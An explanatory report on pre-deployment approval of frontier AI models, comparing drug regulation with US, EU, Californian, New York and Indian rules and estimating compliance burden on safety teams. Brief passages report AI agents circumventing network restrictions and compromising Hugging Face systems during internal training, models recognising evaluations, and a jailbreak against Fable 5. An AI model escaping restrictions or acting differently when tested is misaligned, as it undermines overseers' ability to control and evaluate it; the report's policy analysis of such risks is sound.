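# Compliance burden from pre-deployment approval of AI models

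## What approval before release means

Approval before release is regulation that requires a company to test a product and get a reviewer's permission before putting it on the market. Governments apply it to new drugs and new types of aircraft. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and the heads of some AI companies have proposed it for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Supporters argue that without it, competing developers will skip tests they should run. One concern among opponents is that testing staff who spend their time producing what the reviewer asks for may have less time for dangers nobody has listed yet.

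Before a release, a company's safety team runs capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. The team also does red teaming, which *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) describes as provoking failures on purpose with adversarial prompts. It builds safeguards against the problems it finds and writes the risk report that managers use to decide whether to release the model. Much of this already follows written company policy. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, such policies call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it, and set conditions for halting if the safeguards fall short.

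Testers have little time with a model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists how long testers had with OpenAI's models. METR, an outside group, had three weeks with GPT-5 (released in August 2025) and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (released that November). SecureBio, another outside group, had eight days with GPT-5.5 (released in April 2026). Some testers now get days where they used to get weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A company's own staff can start earlier than outsiders, but they work towards the same release date.

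Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety team of ten has four weeks until a planned release, or forty person-weeks. The reviewer wants a specified set of evaluations, documented in a specified way, which takes twenty-five person-weeks. Without the reviewer, the team would have spent ten person-weeks on those evaluations and thirty on open-ended red teaming and safeguards. The company can cut the red teaming and safeguards work to fifteen person-weeks, hire more people if it can find them, or delay the release by a week and a half. But without the reviewer, the managers might have released the model after two weeks, and the team would never have had thirty person-weeks for that work.

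### Testing joined to a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives the definition of approval regulation that most of the later discussion relies on. Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist and a historian of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines. In approval regulation, a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. A rule counts as approval regulation only if it includes both the testing requirement and a veto, which is the power to forbid or delay the step.

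A drug company tests a molecule on animals, then on healthy volunteers for basic toxicity (Phase I), then on patients for safety and effect (Phases II and III). It sends the results in a very large dossier to the FDA, which decides whether to approve the drug. After approval, the FDA can still order more trials, change the label or pull the drug. In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) adapts a similar procedure from aircraft certification to AI. The reviewer would first authorise training. During training, the reviewer would list the requirements for release (the "specified evidence" in the example above), and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the reviewer would check them.

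Joining the two powers changes how a firm behaves. A regulator that must decide on release needs particular test results, so it comes to govern how firms test as well as whether they do. Its bar for release is probably higher than the firm's own, which gives the firm a reason to test more than it otherwise would. Economists have modelled this effect formally. Importantly for safety teams, Carpenter and Ezell say the experiments before the decision are the main cost of such a regime, far more than the decision itself. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) see a mismatch between administrative timetables and the pace of the technology, so waiting for approval could be a greater burden for AI firms than for drug companies.

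The drug regime grew out of a mass poisoning in 1937. The S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance but not the toxicity. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, as Salvador recounts. Until then, federal law had let the government inspect drugs and remove them only once they were on sale. In 1938 Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug.

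Most rules that apply to a product before release are weaker than approval. Under voluntary testing, AI companies show unreleased models to outside evaluators by choice, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators therefore have to stay on the companies' good side. Registration only requires a firm to identify itself. American food producers register their plants with the FDA, but Carpenter (2024) points out in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that most foods don't need the agency's permission before sale. A disclosure duty also requires the firm to hand over information. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, made developers of certain large models report test results to the government but gave it no power to hold the models back. Conformity assessment is stronger still, because the product can't be sold without it. The EU's AI Act requires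 it for high-risk uses, but in many cases the developer carries out the assessment and no official approves the result.

Under liability, unlike pre-release approval, a firm releases a product when it chooses and pays damages if the product injures someone. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2014) mentions the diet-drug combination Fen-Phen, which damaged hearts and lungs, left the market in 1997 and cost its makers billions of dollars in damages. The threat of such damages can prompt a firm to test before release, but the firm chooses which tests to run.

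A government can also have the power to block a model without having a standard process for testing it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreigners from two models made by the AI company Anthropic (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The company took them offline for everyone. The United States had no standard process for evaluating such models at the time, according to Rasser (2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Pre-deployment review means any outside examination of a model before release, with or without a veto, and approval is its strictest form.

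### False approval and false rejection

A reviewer with a veto can make two kinds of error. A false approval lets a dangerous product through, and a false rejection stops or delays a safe one. (Viscusi and Zeckhauser call a false approval a Type II error, while other writers on the FDA call it Type I.) In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) give the arthritis drug Vioxx as an example of a false approval. An FDA scientist attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003 to its use in place of similar drugs. Their example of a false rejection is the late arrival of beta blockers, a class of heart medicine, in the United States. One critic estimated that the delay of a single beta blocker caused over 10,000 American deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting found no rigorous method behind the figure and no replication of it.

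The public blames reviewers more for false approvals, partly because one toll is backed by an official memorandum while the other is a contested guess. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, written by critics of the agency, attributes this to visibility. People can identify the victims of a harmful drug, and the harm exposes the mistake, but nobody can identify the patients whom a missing drug would have saved. Viscusi and Zeckhauser once taught FDA officials a course in decision analysis and asked why they disliked acting on uncertain estimates of risk. The most common answer was that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe.

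Viscusi and Zeckhauser express the imbalance in a formula. Let *s* be a patient's chance of survival without the drug, *i* the amount by which the drug raises it, *r* the chance that the drug kills, and *w* the weight that the reviewer gives to deaths the drug causes. The reviewer values the drug at *s* + *i* − *wr*. With *w* = 1, the reviewer approves every drug that saves more people than it kills. With *w* = 1.5, the reviewer values a drug that saves fifteen patients in a hundred and kills ten no more than having no drug, though approving it would leave five more patients in every hundred alive.

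Unfamiliar risks also attract extra caution. In a survey reported by Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 91 state judges chose which of two drugs to market. The old drug had a well-established death risk of 1 in 100,000, while the new one had an uncertain risk, best estimated at 1 in 150,000. Fifty-seven percent chose the old drug. A new frontier model always has uncertain risks, like the new drug, so its reviewer always has a reason to ask for one more test, which the developer's staff have to run.

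Regulators also face pressure to approve products faster. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs. A 1992 law gave the FDA fees from drug companies and deadlines to meet, and the median time to approve a standard drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 a decade later. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes an agency attacked both for letting unsafe drugs through and for holding good ones up. A reviewer of AI models would face a handful of very large companies that want to release on schedule and would be at least as well organised as the patients were.

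### What drug approval depends on, and where AI differs

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make drug approval workable. The regulator can identify the products, identify the firms, observe that someone is developing a product, and observe that a firm has run a test. Accepted methods exist for measuring the risks. The structure of the industry also supports approval, because the number of firms is manageable and doctors and insurers enforce rules of their own. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell judged that frontier AI might not yet meet these conditions, but insisted that it could come to do so. Salvador, writing the same year, was more hopeful, arguing that few companies can afford to train such models and that these companies all follow much the same steps.

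Unlike a drug molecule, a model can change after approval, because its developer or customers can train it further or connect it to new tools, and each change may alter what it can do. Someone has to decide when a changed model counts as a new one, and that decision also determines how often a safety team must produce evidence for the reviewer. A model can also cause harm before release, which an unapproved drug usually does not. Carpenter and Ezell had theft in mind, but a more direct case has since occurred. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, concluded that external deployment is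 "no longer the important barrier for harm". If he is right, a rule that concentrates a safety team's effort on the last weeks before release may focus it on the wrong stage.

Carpenter and Ezell think the fit is poorest in measurement. Toxicologists have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades and know how to detect it, how often to expect it and what it leads to. Nobody has a comparable list of outcomes for catastrophic harm from AI, let alone their probabilities. Red teaming helps, but it favours scenarios that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Measurement has become harder in the two years since they wrote. Models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the tests no longer separate them, and some models recognise when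 they are being evaluated. The head of one evaluation company told Axios that a harder test would need unpublished software vulnerabilities, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Oversight of AI developers has moved closer to what approval would need. Carpenter and Ezell contrasted the developers' secrecy with American banking, where government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues find that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Access also does not guarantee that promised tests take place. Five years later, firms had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised for drugs approved in 2008.

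Parts of a supporting industry are also appearing. Several US bills from 2025 and 2026 would license independent organisations to assess models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that many of these bills acknowledge a lack of standards for judging AI tools or the assessors themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that EU rules now require companies to justify going ahead with a release. So more people can look inside the companies than in 2024, but the science of what to look for has not caught up. This is awkward for a safety team because reviewers can demand measurements without knowing which ones reveal danger.

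### Burden, discovery and proxies

Compliance burden is the staff time, money and delay that a rule adds, along with the other work given up to meet it. In the invented example, the reviewer's package took twenty-five person-weeks, but the team would have spent ten of them even without the rule. The burden was therefore fifteen person-weeks, plus whatever the team would have found in that time.

Hazard discovery means finding a previously unknown way a system could cause harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a new model internally on long-running tasks saw failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had learned, and then restored limited use. A list of required tests could have included those evaluations only after the failures had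 been seen.

Proxy compliance means meeting the measure that a reviewer checks without reducing the danger that the measure stands for. Proxies can be useful. The FDA approves many cancer drugs on the evidence of tumour growth, because waiting to count deaths would take years, and this serves patients well as long as tumour growth predicts survival. Proxies become a problem when people work only on the measure. Ren and colleagues, who interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China, use the term "means-ends decoupling" from organisational theory for practices that continue after their purpose is lost. When this happens to red teaming, it becomes a formality and takes up resources meant for finding risks. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly argues that safety documentation helps when teams use it to work through problems, but does little when someone fills it in afterwards just to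 meet a requirement.

A burdensome test can still be useful. To win approval for a drug, a company usually has to run at least two Phase III trials, each on several hundred to 3,000 patients, and few tests in any industry cost more. Merck ran a Phase III trial of its drug Vioxx in patients with colon polyps, a condition very different from the arthritis doctors were prescribing it for. Patients on Vioxx had heart attacks and strokes at twice the rate of the comparison group, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2004, after it had been on sale for five years.

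## The rules AI models face before release

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that requires developers to get a reviewer's permission before releasing a frontier model. China's filing system for public AI services comes closer to such a requirement. American and European rules call for developers to share models, test them, write reports or publish policies, but the company decides whether to release. Both governments can still force a model off the market afterwards. The US government did this to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release.

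### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June, after Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model unusually skilled at hacking. The order's testing provisions cover only the danger of hacking, not others such as biological weapons. They direct officials to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above the threshold.

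Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences. Under the order, nothing in these provisions authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

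The developer hands over the model itself, and the order requires no test results or risk report. The safety team therefore has almost nothing to write, though the review could still take up some of its time. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that participating companies may face more probing questions about training data, model design and red-teaming results. It also says it is unclear what resources the agencies would have to build the benchmark, since the order relies on existing budgets. A reviewer with few testers of its own would have to rely on the company's.

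An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and the White House postponed the signing after industry complained of overregulation. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said the shorter period would let companies comply "without delaying new model releases" (quoted in *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, on the conservative site NewsBusters). That is true only if a company has a model ready for review a month before the planned release. Outside testers have often had much less than a month with recent models. A company whose model is ready later than that must either postpone the release or give the government an earlier version, whose test results may not hold for the final one.

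### When the thirty days begin

Under the order's text, the window comes before the date on which the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and the Congressional Research Service reads it the same way. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and several other news reports place it before the model's public release instead. The order's text takes precedence over these reports, though the framework that implements the order could set different terms.

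Reviewing a model before partners receive it, rather than before its public launch, can move the start of the review weeks earlier. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June 2026 and to the public on 9 July, thirteen days later. If the government had taken a full thirty days to review the model before the partners' preview, the review would have begun in late May, about six weeks before the public launch, and a safety team would have needed a testable model by then.

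Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer can offer only a week. The order sets no deadline for the government to report its findings, because the government formally has no decision to make. A company that waits for an answer therefore has no date to plan around.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the text with staff from a wider group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials did not plan to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

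Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption, citing three sources. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

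Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. This makes the government's tests more relevant, but it also moves the review into the weeks when a company's safety team is busiest and has the least time to fix any problems it finds. Axios also reports that the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the thirty days. It is unclear whether this means government employees or the company's own. If it means the company's, its red team could lose much of its access in the last month before release.

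The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and the right had asked in September for its release. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are large. A smaller developer nearing the frontier cannot design its tests around a standard it hasn't seen. Even the companies with access to the framework have little to base their tests on if it leaves its main terms undefined.

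### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. The two share one underlying model, but Fable, the version for the general public, has more safeguards. The US government had already tested both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous requests.

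On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department issued the export-control order that took both models offline. The order barred only foreign nationals from using them, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. It also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff, who could no longer use the models whose safeguards were in dispute.

The two sides disagree about what prompted the order. In Sacks' account, which Rozenshtein summarises, a trusted partner of both sides (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated a jailbreak that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic describes a narrow technique of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company says this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models,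 including GPT-5.5, could also find. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department most likely relied on an "is informed" letter, which makes a company apply for an export licence immediately, without the usual public rulemaking. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. He doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

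On 26 June the department let a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The department kept the right to bring the controls back. Anthropic also promised to give federal testers pre-release access and to dedicate teams of its own researchers to the government's concerns (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Those researchers' time is a compliance burden, but it comes from a negotiated settlement, and no general rule imposes it on other companies.

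OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to The Information. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and network defenders.

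The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models for the government, then tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had the "green light" (Axios, *Scoop*, 8 July 2026), and the public launch came two days later.

The delay had some value for safety work. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated red teaming to search for universal jailbreaks. According to OpenAI, human testers continued their work during the preview, and the company used it to learn how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work, which is hard to learn without real users. But OpenAI might have run a smaller preview anyway, as Anthropic did with the first Mythos in April, so it is hard to say how much the government's request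 added.

### The charge of licensing in fact

By the end of June, critics were arguing that the United States now effectively licensed AI models. On 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". In July, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute described "a licensing system in disguise" in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*. After the White House finished its framework, the left-leaning Center for American Progress made the same argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner, who wrote that article, expanded on the argument on the legal site Lawfare in October, so the two pieces count as one opinion.

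In their view, developers must in practice comply with White House requests and get its consent before releasing a model, because of what could happen if they refuse. The order makes participation voluntary, but ten days after signing it the government used a different law to shut down a leading Anthropic model. Any developer that now receives a request has to consider that the same could happen to its own product. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI accepted a restriction it openly disliked.

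The administration rejects the description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official cited the order's ban on mandatory licensing and said companies' meetings and tests with government experts are voluntary.

The reply is correct as a statement of law, because neither episode fits Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation. The government used something like a veto on Fable, but only after release and based on evidence that didn't come from a required test. GPT-5.6 was tested and delayed, but OpenAI had agreed to both. The critics describe the pressure on OpenAI more accurately, since Altman himself described the government as approving customers.

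Londoño goes further and predicts retaliation against companies that refuse the tests. The Fable case is weak support for this, because Anthropic had let the government test the model before launch and the model was shut down anyway. Such unpredictability may be worse for a safety team than a strict standard, because the team can't know from any test results that it has done enough. Anthropic argues that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model, since every safeguard now in use has such gaps.

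The critics disagree about what should replace the present system. Londoño opposes FDA-style approval for AI but considers it better than the present system, because an agency acting under a statute must give technical reasons that a company can challenge. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

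Congress has passed no law requiring AI models to be approved before release. On 30 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits, internal controls and oversight by a board-level committee. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the commitment.

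### The European Union

As written, European law requires much more than the American order does. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

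The EU AI Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused.

The Safety and Security chapter turns the general duties into a sequence of tasks. A company first writes a framework stating which levels of risk it will accept. It then checks each model for four named dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for systemic risks not on the list. After running evaluations and working out how each harm could happen, the company compares the results with its framework and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Outside evaluators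 must test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

All of this goes into a Model Report, along with the company's reasons for going ahead with the release. The company sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. There is no waiting period, so the company can file the report and release the model on the same day. The report is due when the model goes on the market, but a company that has supplied a shorter version can send the full one up to 15 business days later.

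The chapter requires safety teams to produce a great deal of documentation by a fixed date. But it also requires them to look for unlisted risks, which the American order does not, so they can cite the code when managers want to cut open-ended red teaming. Compliance with this duty is hard to check, because a reader of the report can see that a search took place but not how thorough it was.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are close to a veto, but the Commission uses them after the company has decided to release. They also give safety teams a reason to write the Model Report for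 a sceptical reader, since the Commission can test the same model and compare its results with the report.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. They must also publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model. The report doesn't need anyone's approval, but it must summarise the developer's risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.

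The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and a company violates the law if it breaks its own framework. Each company chooses what to promise in its framework, and a detailed promise creates more legal risk than a vague one. Lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the published framework general, even if the safety team works to a stricter one.

SB 53 also covers some dangers that arise before release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Safety teams do this work throughout the year, whereas the European report is due at launch.

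The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, and the attorney general could have sued afterwards, so the ban would have worked more like liability than approval. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and those amendments removed the ban. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

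### India's advisory of March 2024

On 1 March 2024, after a public row over what Google's Gemini had written about the prime minister, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent platforms an advisory. It required anyone offering an under-tested or unreliable AI model to Indian users to get the government's explicit permission first. The ministry named no tests, pass mark or deadline for its own answer, so a safety team would have had no way of knowing what evidence to prepare. Lawyers doubted that an advisory could bind anyone. Start-up founders protested, and a minister replied that the advisory was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable output.

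### The rules side by side

The table covers each rule as it applies to a frontier model.

| Rule | Required testing | Veto | Time limit | Published standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Executive Order 14409 and its framework | None; developers may offer the model for government tests | None in law; critics see one in practice | Up to 30 days of access before release to trusted partners; no deadline for findings | No; the benchmark is classified and the framework unpublished |
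| US: export controls, as used on Fable 5 | None | Yes, in effect; used after release | None | None for AI models |
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, including adversarial tests and, in most cases, outside evaluators | None before release; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model afterwards | Report due at release, or 15 business days later with an interim version | Yes, but each company sets its own acceptable level of risk |
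| California: SB 53 | Whatever the company's own framework promises | None | Report due at or before release | Yes for what to publish; no pass mark |
| New York: RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Whatever the company's own framework promises | None | Incident reports within 72 hours | Yes for what to publish; no pass mark |
| India: advisory of 1 March 2024 (replaced after two weeks) | None named | Yes on paper, with doubtful legal force | None for the government's answer | None |

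## What compliance costs and who does the work

Governments usually estimate the burden of a rule in staff hours and money. For a safety team, the larger burden may be the other work it gives up to comply, which those estimates leave out.

### The parts of the burden

Writing and record-keeping are the most visible parts of compliance. New York's amended RAISE Act requires a transparency report for every new frontier model and every substantially modified version of an old one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers therefore have to decide whether each update is substantial and be ready to defend that decision, even when no report is due. *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) describes similar hidden work under US rules on dangerous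 pathogens, where institutions spent time documenting why an exemption applied and reviewing many research proposals that turned out to need no oversight.

Required tests usually cost more than reports, and a rule can force a test without mentioning it. In 2017 the US government required laboratories to keep records showing that their methods for killing pathogens worked. The rule did not explicitly require them to repeat their validation experiments, but they had to repeat them to get data for the records. A law that requires only a summary of an AI developer's risk assessments can likewise force the developer to run tests.

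A company loses sales while it waits to release a model. The delay may not add to the safety team's work, and can even give the team more time with the model, as OpenAI's partner preview of GPT-5.6 did. But some delays keep experts from working. Lisa Hensley, a US Army virologist quoted by Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, needed about a month in 1998 to get clearance for a top-security laboratory. By around 2010, new staff needed six to nine months before they could even start training in a less restricted laboratory.

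Legal exposure includes fines, lawsuits and the caution they produce. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, describes a survey in which many pathogen researchers worried that accidentally breaking a rule would damage their careers. An AI company that can be fined for a false statement will want its lawyers to check each report, and the lawyers will need the researchers to explain the contents.

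The last part is the opportunity cost, the work people would have done without the rule. Berger and colleagues found good figures for some direct costs of the pathogen rules but "little, if any, quantitative data" on lost research and lost skills. A safety team's losses are even harder to count, because nobody can list the hazards the team would have found in the weeks spent on compliance. Yet this part matters most here, because compliance may take a safety team away from looking for the dangers that the rule is meant to prevent, whereas in most industries it takes people away from making products.

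### What the published estimates cover

Most of the European figures concern high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants, so they are of little use for estimating the costs for frontier models. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system costing €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Other estimates are much higher. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, cite a 2021 estimate of up to 17 percent of a system's total expense and a 2024 estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system. Part of the spread is probably due to differences in what companies already do, since a company with no quality controls has to build them from scratch.

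The 2021 figures cannot include the EU's duties on frontier models. European lawmakers only turned to generative AI in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS.

California's estimates are also about companies that use AI. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines the state's forecast for new privacy rules that could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses. Economists working for the state talked to people in the industry and concluded that a privacy risk assessment would take 120 hours in the first year. They multiplied this by a blended wage of $56.40 an hour for clerks, compliance officers and lawyers, which gave $6,768 per business. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire consultants, whose rate of $148 an hour would raise the cost to $17,760.

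Rinehart found an official estimate for frontier developers in a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024. The rule would have required companies to report on their most advanced models and largest computing clusters every quarter, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across no more than fifteen companies. With fifteen companies, that averages 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's time. Three industry groups told the department that its estimate was much too low.

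Rinehart then asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer at an affected company. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. He offers these as a rough check on the official number, and they can hardly be more than that, because the chatbots had no company records to work from. Official estimates can be badly wrong too. In a 2018 review of 200 of them, the Government Accountability Office found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

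The figures for state frontier laws are weaker. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an anonymous and unverified document generated by a chatbot, estimates that compliance takes 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 hours a year after that. It also appears to describe the act before amendments shrank it, so a legislator could not responsibly rely on it.

Even 2,800 hours is less than a year and a half of one person's work, which a leading AI company can easily pay for. But the Commerce Department's figure covers only reporting, and Carpenter and Ezell expect experiments to be the main cost of an approval regime. None of the estimates above includes the cost of a full set of required tests followed by a decision on release. The usual method also values each hour at the worker's wage, so an hour of a red teamer's time counts the same whether they would otherwise have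 been idle or found a serious flaw.

### The argument that approval draws effort from safety work

The worry about displaced safety work has four premises:

1. Reviewers want evidence that takes expert judgement to produce.
2. Few people have the expertise.
3. Companies will not hire enough more of them to cover the new work.
4. The work that the experts drop would have reduced danger more than the evidence does.

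If all four are true, the testing half of an approval regime makes models more dangerous, and the veto would have to stop enough bad releases to offset that.

Anthropic raised an early version of the worry in a July 2024 letter about California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very large models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophes. Anthropic objected to letting the state enforce its view of good precautions before any harm had occurred. It warned that officials could easily be wrong about what works, and that companies would then face burdensome requirements that prevented little harm. This argument mainly supports the fourth premise. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it that September.

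The company has since moved towards stronger rules. In 2025 it proposed a law that would require only the largest developers to disclose their safety practices, one of the lightest of the nine frameworks that CSIS compares. By the time of the Fable dispute, it supported a statutory power to block unsafe releases. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued for spending the time gained from slower development on safety research. On that view, delay can give safety staff more time for research, although it can also take up some of their time.

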